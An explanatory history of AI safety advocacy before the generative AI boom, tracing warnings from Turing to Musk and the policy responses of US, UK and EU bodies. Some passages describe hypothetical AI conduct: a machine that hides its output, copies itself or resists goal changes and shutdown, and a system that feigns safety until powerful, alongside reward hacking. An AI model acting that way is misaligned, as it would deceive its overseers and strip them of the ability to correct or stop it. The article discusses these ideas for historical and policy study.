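# Why AI safety advocates struggled to get policymakers to slow AI development before the generative AI boom

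## Who warned about advanced AI, and what they asked for

AI safety advocates are people and organisations who seek action on artificial intelligence (AI) because they think advanced systems might cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. From the early 2010s until OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, a small group of researchers, philosophers, donors and technology executives warned that people might lose control of such systems. No government adopted a policy of slowing AI development for that reason. Slowing here means any deliberate reduction in the pace of development, from requiring proof of safety before a project goes ahead to halting some kinds of work. ChatGPT's release began the generative AI boom, a surge of public use, investment and political attention that changed the debate.

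Most of the warnings were about systems that did not yet exist, such as artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI is a hypothetical AI that could match or exceed people across the full range of intellectual tasks. A superintelligence would be far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Advocates spoke of existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. They came to call the technical side of the problem alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend.

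### The argument for loss of control

The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity that bankrupts its owner with unsaleable stock before he learns that he should have stopped it. A far more capable machine might have a model of the world that includes the owner, and rank plans by how many bottles each would yield. It might predict a million bottles if nobody interferes and a thousand if the owner switches it off tomorrow. With an even chance of a switch-off, the expected output is about 500,000 bottles. A plan that cuts that chance to one in a hundred, say by hiding the growing stock or copying the program to another computer, ranks higher because it raises the expected output to about 990,000. A plan that keeps the owner from changing the machine's goal also ranks higher, because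 a machine with a different goal would make fewer bottles. The calculation requires neither malice nor a will to live. The machine may even predict correctly that the owner wants fewer bottles, but his wishes don't affect the ranking unless the designers include them in it.

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom later divided this reasoning into two theses, which Brundage (2015) explained to newcomers in *Taking superintelligence seriously*. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so an agent as clever as Einstein could want only to count blades of grass. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals would find many of the same intermediate goals useful, such as staying in operation, keeping their final goals intact and acquiring resources. If both are true, an intelligent system will not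 necessarily be benevolent, and even a harmless-sounding goal can bring it into conflict with people who need the same resources. Testing might not expose the problem. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) pointed out in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that an unsafe system could imitate a safe one until it had enough power, because it could not pursue its goal if it were destroyed.

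The charity evaluator GiveWell treated these dangers as conditional in *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), an overview it wrote while exploring whether the field deserved money. Losing control would seem to require a system of very broad scope that acts as an agent, choosing actions by their likely consequences. Narrower tools might arrive long before such a system and change the situation. GiveWell also thought it highly uncertain how fast AI would pass from subhuman to superhuman ability; in chess, going from the level of a strong club player to beating the best human players had taken decades. It still judged the risk plausible enough, and the stakes large enough, to justify preparing for it.

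### From Turing to Joy

The worry is nearly as old as the electronic computer. Around 1951 the British mathematician Alan Turing gave a lecture to a society in Manchester titled *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory*. He said that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits on one another, so that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". It is unclear how seriously he meant this, since the scholarly article *Irony with a Point* points out that his target was intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs. He also did not think the matter urgent. According to *Mocking AI Panic*, an article on the history of such fears, Turing called the prospect "remote" but "not astronomically remote" and expected it, if at all, within a thousand years.

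By the time Wiener published in *Science* in May 1960, a program that learned to play checkers could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice. Wiener worried most about speed, because a person who cannot follow what a fast machine is doing may not know when to turn it off, even with the switch in reach. He wrote that people had therefore better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He also rejected the assumption that the faster people rush to use new powers, the better. That comes close to an argument for slowing down, but Wiener concluded only that scientists have a duty to imagine where their work might lead, and he asked governments for nothing.

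The statistician I. J. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, thought that machines able to design better machines would produce an "explosion" of ability, which might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race. The important thing, he thought, was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Six years later, Good (1965) centred his argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* on the move from human-level to superhuman machines, and later writers have quoted him ever since. The science-fiction author Vernor Vinge took up the idea in the 1990s in his essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Good, however, wanted such a machine built soon, writing that "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He added that it would be the last invention people need make only if it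 was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

In April 2000, Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published an essay in the magazine *Wired* calling for restraint in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. He feared that products of all three might copy themselves, and that building them would require knowledge rather than the rare materials and large installations needed for nuclear weapons. He expected computers to be powerful enough for intelligent robots by about 2030. He thought defensive shields would be impossible to build in time and at least as dangerous as the threats they were meant to stop. He therefore proposed what he called relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

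Joy cited as a precedent the United States' decision to stop developing biological weapons without waiting for other countries, which was followed by international conventions on biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993. He wanted similar verification on a much larger scale, along with a code of conduct under which scientists and engineers would report forbidden work even if doing so harmed them personally. He conceded that this would be harder than controlling the atom bomb, because companies were developing the new technologies for sale and inspections would conflict with trade secrets and personal privacy.

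Critics replied that relinquishment was not feasible. In *Promise and Peril*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) called these developments inevitable and proposed ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead. *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future*, a reply from the transhumanist movement, which hopes to improve human beings through technology, lists global relinquishment among "obviously unrealistic policies".

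### The organisations and the open letter

In July 2000, three months after Joy's essay, twenty-year-old Eliezer Yudkowsky and two backers, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). By MIRI's own account, its founders wanted to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI, the opposite of Joy's aim. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Yudkowsky changed his mind between 2000 and 2003, when he realised that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality.

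By 2010 the institute had considered Joy's request and set it aside. Yudkowsky and his co-authors argued that restricting AI would forgo benefits as large as the dangers, since well-designed AI might help eradicate diseases and avert nuclear risks. They also argued that these benefits, along with AI's competitive advantages, would make a restrictive global treaty difficult to enforce. The institute preferred to work on "Friendly AI", meaning systems whose benevolent motives stay stable while they improve themselves. Yudkowsky and his colleagues also wanted research into emulating human brains, models of how AI might develop, and better forecasting. They proposed studying international cooperation as well, because an arms race might go to whichever competitor gave up the most safety for speed, a pressure that later writers call a race dynamic.

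The institute's case reached donors partly through effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to decide how their money and careers can do the most good. GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) records that followers of the charity evaluator had asked several times what it thought of donating to the institute. GiveWell's interest in large, neglected risks grew into Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that later gave MIRI millions.

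Two British university centres joined the effort. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, under Bostrom, studied questions about the future of civilisation, and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) studied threats that could lead to human extinction. Bostrom had been publishing on extinction since 2002, but his book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the subject to a far wider audience, and Bill Gates and Elon Musk recommended it.

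Much of the book's urgency rests on a simple model in which a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort going into improving it, which Bostrom calls optimisation power, divided by the difficulty of improving it, which he calls recalcitrance. While people supply the effort, growth depends on their numbers and skill. Once the system makes most of the improvements itself, each one adds to the effort behind the next, and growth can accelerate sharply unless the difficulty rises just as fast. Brundage collected early objections. The economist Robin Hanson doubted that one project could outpace the rest of the world, since intelligence consists of many separate skills with no single way to improve them all. The researcher Katja Grace found little evidence that more funding reliably speeds up progress, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio suspected that growing complexity might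 stop machines and people at a similar point.

The book's main policy proposal was differential technological development, which meant speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, without necessarily slowing technology as a whole. Bostrom did include an instruction to "retard the development of dangerous and harmful technologies", but Brundage complained that Bostrom gave little guidance on which technologies to hold back or how to do it.

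In the same year, the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in *The Huffington Post* that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might be the last. They wanted more serious research on the risks. Russell's involvement mattered because, as co-author of a leading AI textbook, he was hard to dismiss as an outsider.

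Tegmark also led the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a volunteer-run organisation in Boston that works to reduce existential risks. In January 2015 it published an open letter calling for "expanded research aimed at ensuring that increasingly capable AI systems are robust and beneficial". The signatories included scientists, entrepreneurs and prominent machine-learning researchers. The letter linked to a list of research priorities that became *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Loss of control was one of many items on the list, so people could have signed for reasons ranging from alarm about extinction to an interest in reliable software. GiveWell found the letter encouraging but admitted that it did not know how far the signatories thought loss of control was worth studying.

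Musk gave FLI $10 million for research grants. FLI invited proposals on computer science, law, economics and education, and offered to fund centres that would compare possible AI policies, from industry guidelines to mandatory regulation. One suggested test of a good policy was whether it avoided stifling desirable technology.

MIRI, the oldest of the organisations, cut back its public outreach to concentrate on mathematics, and in 2018 it began keeping most new research undisclosed by default. Meanwhile, DeepMind and OpenAI, two companies with roots in the same circles, were building increasingly capable systems. In 2022, the last year before the boom, Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", which listed reasons to expect disaster.

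### A scale of requests

The warnings differ less in their picture of the danger than in what the people who gave them wanted done. Five kinds of request, in rising order of restraint, cover nearly all of them:

1. **Fund safety research:** pay people to work out how to keep advanced systems under control.
2. **Monitor progress:** track what AI can do and how it affects society.
3. **Regulate:** set binding rules on how people build or use AI, without aiming to reduce the pace.
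4. **Slow down:** reduce the pace deliberately, for example by demanding proof of safety first.
5. **Stop:** halt some or all AI development, for good or until someone solves the safety problem.

Steps 4 and 5 both count as a slowdown.

| Year | Who warned | What they wanted | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1951 | Turing | No request | None |
| 1960 | Wiener | Care over the machine's purpose; forethought by scientists | None |
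| 1965 | Good | Early construction of an ultraintelligent machine | None: he wanted speed |
| 2000 | Joy | Relinquishment of the most dangerous work, with inspections | 5, for some kinds of work |
| 2010 | Yudkowsky and colleagues | Research on Friendly AI, forecasting and cooperation | 1 |
| 2014 | Bostrom | Research on control; holding back dangerous technologies in principle | 1, with a gesture towards 4 |
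| 2014 | Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek | More research on the risks | 1 |
| 2015 | FLI's open letter | Research on robust and beneficial AI | 1 |

Only Bill Joy called for giving up development of dangerous technologies, and robotics was just one of the three he discussed. Nick Bostrom's principle of differential technological development suggests slowing AI, but his book *Superintelligence* proposed no measure that officials could adopt. Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence planned to follow the technology's effects on work and daily life for a century. In 2017, Elon Musk urged American state governors to regulate AI.

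Some of the field's own supporters were wary of regulation. In 2015 GiveWell's staff wrote that the risks and the policy options were poorly understood and that "advocating for regulation would be premature". They saw unwarranted regulation as a possible harm of funding the field, but thought technical research might make regulation less likely, because it would seem less necessary if computer scientists visibly took the risks seriously.

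MIRI was founded to speed up AI development, but it eventually moved all the way to step 5. MIRI (2024) described an extinction-level catastrophe as extremely likely unless governments together suspend frontier AI research, meaning work on the most advanced systems. MIRI now holds that development should stop altogether until researchers solve the alignment problem. Its campaign for a halt came after the release of ChatGPT.

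### The size of the field

These requests came from very few people. In August 2015 GiveWell could list only five organisations working on the risks: MIRI, FHI, CSER, FLI and the Stanford study. MIRI took in $1,237,557 in 2014, FHI had a budget of about $1 million for 2013, and the other three were too new to have figures. Musk's gift was more than four times the yearly income of MIRI and FHI combined, but over 300 applicants asked FLI for nearly $100 million, far more than the gift could cover.

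GiveWell found that very little of the attention to the risks of advanced AI had come from people with substantial knowledge of machine learning. One of its own two main advisers on the subject, Jacob Steinhardt, was still a doctoral student. The other was Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

Funding grew faster than public presence over the next five years. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 and $3.75 million in 2017, and in 2020 it committed $7.7 million over two years, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Each year of the 2020 grant was worth about three times MIRI's 2014 revenue. By then MIRI was almost entirely a research organisation, so its larger budget did little to bring a slowdown proposal before a legislature.

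### Five explanations

There are five competing explanations for why AI development did not slow before the boom: the warnings attracted people and money to the companies building AI, which sped up development; advocates seldom asked for a slowdown; the evidence at the time did not justify one; governments wanted AI to advance faster; and legislatures act on visible, present harm, not forecasts of extinction.

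## How the warnings reached governments, and what came back

In April 2026, as the first witness in his lawsuit against OpenAI, Elon Musk testified that he met with President Barack Obama in 2015 and "just wanted to warn him about AI". According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*, OpenAI's lead counsel, William Savitt, asked whether anyone but Musk had ever claimed that the meeting was about AI safety. Over hours of questioning, Savitt implied that Musk worried most about safety when somebody else was in control.

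Musk told this story before the lawsuit, on Joe Rogan's podcast in September 2018. He added that Obama had listened, though the only source for that is still Musk himself. Obama gave the story some indirect support in October 2016, when he told *Wired* that he had spoken to people like Musk who were concerned about superintelligent machines. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* includes the remark. So the warning did reach the president at some point. It remains unsettled whether that was the purpose of the 2015 meeting, and none of these accounts mentions a policy that Musk asked Obama to adopt.

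### The White House consultation of 2016

Advocates put their case to the American government in writing in the summer of 2016. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president, had announced in May that it wanted to learn more about the benefits and risks of AI. It held five public workshops, attended by more than 2,000 people, including one on safety and control in Pittsburgh on 28 June. OSTP also asked for written comments and received 161.

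Anyone could reply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). In the first pages of replies, one citizen cited the film *The Terminator* and predicted that self-aware robots would wipe out humanity. Another respondent was most interested in safety and control but still wanted AI developed "to the utmost". The closest to a call for a halt among the first seventeen entries came from a "Concerned Truck Driver", who warned that AI research would automate the job and drive unemployment back to 2008 crisis levels.

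The organisations that feared extinction asked for less than the truck driver did. In one of MIRI's two replies, Andrew Critch argued that the scientists who eventually build AGI will need a "security mindset", the habit of looking for ways a system might fail, as computer security teams do when they try to break into their own systems. He thought machine-learning researchers had too little of this habit because in their field it is often faster to build something and see what happens.

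MIRI's other reply, from Nate Soares, explained that the worry was about badly specified goals, not about machines that become conscious and rebel, as in films. Soares wanted the government to give designers incentives to cooperate, perhaps across companies and countries, so that they would not race one another. But he argued that experts were deeply uncertain about the future of AI and that AI research might save lives in the near term, so "we recommend against broad regulatory interventions in this space". He wanted the effort to go into technical research on safety and control.

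Nick Bostrom replied for FHI with four research topics that he considered ready for funding:

- **Scalable oversight:** keeping a learning system's behaviour as intended when human feedback becomes rare or stops.
- **Interruptibility:** removing the incentive for a system to resist people who try to stop it.
- **Reward hacking:** preventing a system from taking its objective so literally that it finds destructive shortcuts.
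- **Value learning:** inferring what people want without asking them directly, even when they are not perfectly rational.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, replying for FLI, said public money was necessary because AI research yields valuable products that pay for more AI research, but can leave work on safety, ethics and policy short of funds. The Cambridge philosopher Huw Price recalled I. J. Good's estimate of the value of an ultraintelligent machine. Good started from an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth £100,000 million to the economy, and guessed that the machine might be worth a million times as much. He added that the sign was uncertain, meaning that the machine might instead cause a loss of that size.

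Other respondents told the White House to disregard the fear. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading society of AI researchers, reported that most researchers were sceptical of superintelligence as Bostrom described it, and said that nobody should curtail research because of "false perceptions of threat". The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, traced fears of rogue AI to the belief that machines can acquire a will and a consciousness of their own, a belief Soares had disowned. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, thought doomsday scenarios belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs". To argue for leaving the industry alone, it also quoted the safety advocates at FLI, who had written that the best way to win the race between the power of technology and the wisdom to manage it was to support safety research, not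 to impede the technology.

A few replies fitted neither camp. Manuel Beltran of the aircraft maker Boeing called the benefits of AGI dubious and its consequences "ominous", and wanted long-term work on the ethics of pursuing it. AAAI, though sceptical, suggested that the government consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings, such as high-speed financial trading, so that people could oversee them. This would have restricted how people use AI, not how fast they develop it, but it was a firmer limit than anything MIRI excerpted from its own reply or those of FHI and FLI.

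### "Little impact on current policy"

The official answer came on 12 October 2016 in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the federal government. A subcommittee of officials from more than a dozen departments and agencies drafted it. They took the fear seriously enough to describe it, from an explosion of machine intelligence to a humanity "extinct at worst", but concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy".

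Part of the officials' reasoning was that general AI was at least decades away, which they called the consensus of private-sector experts. The covering letter expressed high confidence that machines would not reach broadly human-level intelligence in the next 20 years. The officials were wary of forecasts because of the poor record of earlier predictions. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would beat people at chess within ten years, but it took forty. A review of 95 predictions made between 1950 and 2012 found that most forecasters had expected general AI in the next 20 years. The officials also doubted that an intelligence explosion was likely, or even possible, since machines might keep improving gradually after they passed the human level.

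The council also made an argument that did not depend on dates. It held that the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. Dealing with existing problems of security, privacy and safety would build the capacity to deal with more speculative ones later, while researchers studied the longer term. If so, officials could set those policies without deciding who was right about superintelligence.

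That conclusion depends on which policies are under consideration. More safety research is sensible whether the worst outcome is dangerous superintelligence or an unreliable car. But the best policy on slowing development may depend on whether the fears are justified. A slowdown would sacrifice a great deal for little benefit if they are unfounded, but it might provide time that nothing else could if they are justified. The council did not work through this option, and had little reason to after its consultation. It reported a general consensus among the commenters that broad regulation of AI research or practice would be inadvisable at the time, and MIRI, among the most alarmed of them, had said the same.

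The officials hedged by citing a survey in which half of the AI researchers who responded gave human-level AI at least an even chance by 2040, then 24 years away. The officials called such predictions highly uncertain, and they had also asked researchers how a government might notice that general AI was approaching. Some would look for a single system that handles broad and loosely defined tasks, such as a robot that does all the housework as well as a person. Others would look for one method that replaces several specialised ones, or for progress on specific problems such as transfer learning, in which a system uses what it learned in one task to learn another faster.

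The council therefore recommended that its subcommittee track such milestones and report on them to senior officials, that the government watch progress abroad, and that companies keep the government informed. The council noted that monitoring would become harder if competition made the laboratories secretive. These recommendations fall under step 2 of the scale, monitoring progress, one step above what the safety organisations had mainly requested.

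The same document recommended more AI research. The government had spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research and development in 2015, and the council wanted that to rise steadily, partly to speed up progress. The document quoted Jason Furman, chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers, whose biggest worry about AI was that the country did not have enough of it.

MIRI called the result "very promising" and the recommendations on AGI reasonable. Bill Hibbard was more critical. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (2016), he objected to a passage that likened the promise of AI to the effects of mobile computing. He thought a better comparison was the appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain. He suspected that the officials had knowingly understated AI's impact to avoid alarming the public, but he was guessing at their motives.

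### Obama and the power cord

Obama's own views appeared on the day of the report. *Wired* had invited him to edit an issue, and it published his conversation with Joi Ito, the director of the MIT Media Lab, online on 12 October, according to MIT News. Scott Dadich, the magazine's editor, asked him about the concerns of Musk and Bostrom. In the extracts that the Future of Humanity Institute published, Obama first discussed specialised systems, such as an algorithm that upsets the stock market by maximising its owner's profits or one whose only job is to penetrate the nuclear codes. He said he had told his national security team not to worry "as much yet about machines taking over the world" and to worry instead about hostile groups and states breaking into computer systems.

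Ito mentioned that a few people saw a fairly high chance of general AI within ten years. He thought it would take a dozen or two breakthroughs, and that people could watch for them. Obama joked that somebody would just have to stay close to the power cord and pull it at the right moment. Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning about fast machines gave reason to doubt that anybody would recognise that moment soon enough. That summer, Bostrom had asked the White House to fund research on systems that would not resist being interrupted.

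The joke reflected a policy of watching. Obama thought it somewhat prudent to have benchmarks that would show general intelligence "developing on the horizon". If it took three decades or five, he thought, later generations would see it coming and work out what to do. This assumed that the signs would be clear and would leave enough time to act, which the advocates doubted.

Dadich also asked about an arms race. Obama answered that international norms and verification methods for cybersecurity, and for AI in particular, were at an early stage. He thought the United States could offer to restrain itself if others did the same, but observed that Russia, China and Iran did not always share American values. The offer concerned cyberattacks more than AI research, and nobody in the extracts suggests slowing AI development.

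### The first legislative inquiries

The British House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published *Robotics and artificial intelligence* on the same day that the White House reported on AI. The committee judged it too soon to regulate the whole sector but wanted careful scrutiny of the ethical, legal and social questions to begin at once. It proposed a standing commission on AI at the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for data science. In November 2017, ministers instead announced an advisory body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation.

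The US Senate held its hearing on 30 November 2016, six years before the release of ChatGPT. It was the first in Congress devoted solely to AI, according to *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Ted Cruz. Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the hearing, opened with the economic promise of AI and the danger of ceding leadership to China and Russia. The witnesses came from Microsoft, OpenAI, Carnegie Mellon University, NASA and a cancer centre, and none came from MIRI, FHI or FLI.

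Cruz raised the fear anyway. He mentioned Skynet, the murderous computer network of the *Terminator* films, and asked whether Musk was right that AI might be "summoning the demon". The Computing Research Association's *Senate Committee Examines the “Dawn of Artificial Intelligence”* (2016) reports that the witnesses saw no imminent threat. Andrew Moore of Carnegie Mellon compared existing systems to "idiot savants" that could handle only very specific data. The witnesses all agreed that it was time to start thinking about the dangers, but the recommendation the senators heard most often was to invest in basic research.

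OpenAI's Greg Brockman was the witness closest to the advocates' circles, since Musk then co-chaired the organisation. In *Statement of Greg Brockman*, he told the senators that the field was moving from narrow systems to general ones, seven weeks after the White House had described a broad chasm between the two. He wanted more research funding, public contests to measure progress, and early coordination between industry and government on safety, security and ethics. He ended with the line "The best way to ensure a good future is to invent it," and wanted the United States to lead the development of AI.

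### Musk and the governors

On 15 July 2017, Musk told the summer meeting of the National Governors Association in Rhode Island that AI was a fundamental risk to civilisation. He argued that governments usually regulate after something has gone wrong, which would be too late with AI.

Doug Ducey, the Republican governor of Arizona, told Musk that he still did not understand what kind of regulation Musk had in mind beyond slowing down, and that policymakers do not typically get in front of entrepreneurs or innovators. Ducey himself had welcomed Uber's self-driving cars to Arizona in December 2016, after California objected to Uber testing them without a permit. Musk replied that the first task was to learn as much as possible about the problem.

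This was a rare case in which an elected official heard the word "slow" and considered it, though he then set it aside. Ducey objected on principle that the state should not stand in the way of inventors, and no amount of detail would have answered that objection. His practical objection was that Musk had described a danger and a general attitude towards it, but had not named a measure that a governor could sign as a bill or an order. Musk's suggestion that officials study the question first was sensible, but it also gave them a reason to do nothing yet.

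On Rogan's podcast in September 2018, Musk said he had tried for years to persuade people to slow AI down and to regulate it, but "nobody listened". This accurately describes the results but understates the attention he received. Cruz had put his words to a Senate panel, and another committee chair had quoted him only three months before the podcast.

### Lords, representatives and a state resolution

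In April 2018 a House of Lords select committee published *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* after a much longer inquiry that concentrated on systems in use or close to it. The peers proposed a code of principles, one of which was that nobody should give AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings. They were as cautious about legislation as the Commons committee had been, and wrote, "Blanket AI-specific regulation, at this stage, would be inappropriate." The government agreed in June.

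A House of Representatives hearing on 26 June 2018 came closer to the advocates' subject. Its stated purpose was to understand the difference between narrow and general AI, and to examine research that might lead to general AI. According to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2018), the Virginia Republican Barbara Comstock opened by quoting Musk's view that AI posed "vastly more risk" than North Korea. She asked whether people might one day lose control of their own machines. She called the idea far-fetched, but granted that serious people were discussing it. She said that general AI was decades away and that her constituents were concerned about cybersecurity, privacy and jobs.

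Brockman, again a witness, disputed the timing. He testified that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every three and a half months for about six years, a 300,000-fold increase. At the pace of Moore's law, the older rule of thumb for progress in computer hardware, the increase would have been twelvefold. He did not claim to know whether this would lead to AGI, but thought it unwise to be confident that it would not. He also warned that a military arms race could pressure a country to deploy AGI before anyone had verified that it was safe, and said any project to build AGI should leave "enough time to get safety right".

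Four years before the boom, members of Congress had on record a warning from inside the industry that AGI might arrive early and that haste would be dangerous. Brockman mainly recommended that governments measure progress in AI, which he hoped would also put officials from different countries in contact. He advised caution without panic. Nothing in his testimony required the committee to consider whether his own company should slow down.

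California's legislature gave the advocates their clearest endorsement. In August 2018 it adopted a resolution by Kevin Kiley, a Republican assemblyman, supporting the 23 Asilomar principles as guiding values for AI development and public policy. Participants at an FLI conference in Asilomar, California, had agreed on the principles in January 2017. Several address the advocates' central fears, including the principles that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, that systems able to improve or copy themselves should be strictly controlled, and that planning for catastrophic or existential risks should match their expected impact. The resolution had no legal force, so companies did not have to change anything. Slower development is not among the principles either, although the one on cutting corners would probably slow development if competitors followed it.

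### The European expert group

*No red lines*, by the journalists Klöver and Fanta, gives the fullest account of how a warning disappeared from an official text. In 2018 the European Commission set up a group of 52 experts to write ethical guidelines for AI and then advise on regulation and investment. Klöver and Fanta tell the story of the drafting from interviews with members of the group, including Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher of mind.

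The group asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to define "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should ever do with AI. After several workshops they proposed, among others, research on autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, automated facial identification, and AI systems that conceal what they are. Industry representatives then pressed for the term to be removed from the whole document, and it was removed, along with the word "non-negotiable". The document instead referred to tensions and trade-offs that developers should weigh and record. That March, Metzinger (2019) told an audience at the European Parliament that "There are no non-negotiable Red Lines any more" and that industry dominated the guidelines.

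The group's membership supports his claim about the numbers. Klöver and Fanta counted 23 experts from companies such as Google, Nokia and IBM, or 26 including the lobby associations, compared with four ethics specialists. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC confirmed that industry members had played down the risks. She named the head of the trade association Digitaleurope, who declined to comment, as the leading opponent of the red lines.

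A section on long-term risks was also cut, though industry was not the main obstacle to keeping it. Metzinger and others had written about systems that might become so intelligent that they acted independently, or that might develop consciousness or a morality of their own. Metzinger considered these outcomes very unlikely but did not think they should be ignored for that reason. The computer scientist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to leave the group if the passage stayed. Only a footnote remained, recording that some members saw superintelligence and artificial consciousness as possible long-term risks, while "many others consider this unrealistic".

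Dignum and Floridi both worked in AI ethics, the study of harms from AI already in use, such as discrimination and surveillance. Floridi told EUobserver that when he tried to interest the EU in AI ethics in 2016, a remarkable number of people said he was wasting their time. EUobserver also reported that he had extensive funding ties to large technology companies. Those ties could raise suspicion about his motives, but many researchers without them shared his view of superintelligence.

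A ban on research into autonomous weapons, the subject of one of the two deletions, would have slowed AI development by halting work in one small area, though for reasons that had more to do with war than with loss of control. The deleted section on long-term risks, as Klöver and Fanta describe it, asked only that readers not ignore them. Olle Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician who had helped Metzinger with text that the group did not adopt, shared his disappointment in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) when the guidelines appeared on 8 April.

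Even so, Metzinger thought the guidelines were the best in the world. In the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, which excerpts his newspaper article, he calls them a compromise he is "not proud" of and adds that the United States and China have nothing comparable. The guidelines were also voluntary. When the Commission followed them with a White Paper on regulation in February 2020, two of the group's ethicists complained in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts. The AI Act, which grew out of this process, regulates AI mainly according to its uses.

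### A sentence in the British strategy

By 2021 advocates in Britain had become better at asking for things a ministry could do. That June the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord and two colleagues published *Future Proof*, a set of proposals to the British government on extreme risks. On AI, they suggested that the government follow research progress more closely and bring in more technical expertise.

In the government's National AI Strategy, published in September, ministers said they took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" and the unforeseeable changes it would mean for the country and the world. No earlier document in this history contains a comparable statement. The term "non-aligned" came from the advocates' vocabulary. Officials were to assess long-term safety and risks across departments and consider whether the government had enough technical expertise.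 The resemblance to *Future Proof* suggests influence but does not prove it. The strategy was a ten-year plan to make Britain a "global AI superpower", and the sentence on AGI did not qualify that aim.

| Date | Channel | What the speakers wanted | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Musk's meeting with Obama | To warn him about AI, by Musk's disputed account | Obama listened, according to Musk |
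| Summer 2016 | White House consultation | MIRI, FHI and FLI: safety research; MIRI: no broad regulation | "Little impact on current policy"; monitoring and more AI research |
| October 2016 | House of Commons committee | The committee: a standing commission on AI | A Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation |
| November 2016 | US Senate hearing | OpenAI: research money, measurement, coordination on safety | Interest in innovation and in keeping the American lead |
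| July 2017 | Musk's speech to US governors | Regulation before harm occurs | Ducey asked what that meant beyond slowing down |
| April 2018 | House of Lords committee | The committee: a code of principles, no blanket regulation | The government agreed on regulation |
| June 2018 | US House hearing | OpenAI: measurement of progress towards AGI | The chair thought AGI decades away |
| August 2018 | California legislature | Endorsement of the Asilomar principles | A resolution without legal force |
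| 2018–2019 | EU expert group | Metzinger: red lines and a section on long-term risks | No red lines; a footnote on long-term risks |
| September 2021 | UK National AI Strategy | Ord and colleagues: monitoring and expertise | A promise to take the risk of non-aligned AGI seriously |

### Placing people in government

Meanwhile, some of the field's donors had chosen a slower route, paying to train technical experts who could work in government. The National Science and Technology Council had written in 2016 that agencies could not regulate AI well without such experts on their own staff. Few existed, and fewer still had thought about catastrophic risks. Training them early made sense for donors who expected these questions to become urgent later.

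Open Philanthropy made the largest investment of this kind in 2019, when it gave $55 million to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University in Washington. Its first director, Jason Matheny, had worked at FHI before he ran IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. CSET studied subjects that officials already cared about, including computer chips, the supply of AI researchers and China's ambitions, and briefed them on its findings. It did not campaign against AI. Matheny also served on the US national security commission on AI, and in 2021 he joined the White House staff.

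Fellowships worked on a smaller scale. In 2021, Open Philanthropy began a technology policy fellowship that trained people with relevant expertise and paid for them to work in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, founded in 2022, took over the model. Fellows work for their host offices. They can explain a technical point or draft a question for a hearing, but they cannot put a slowdown on the agenda of a senator who does not want one. The first fellows started work in 2022, less than a year before ChatGPT appeared.

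## The view that the warnings sped AI up through the companies

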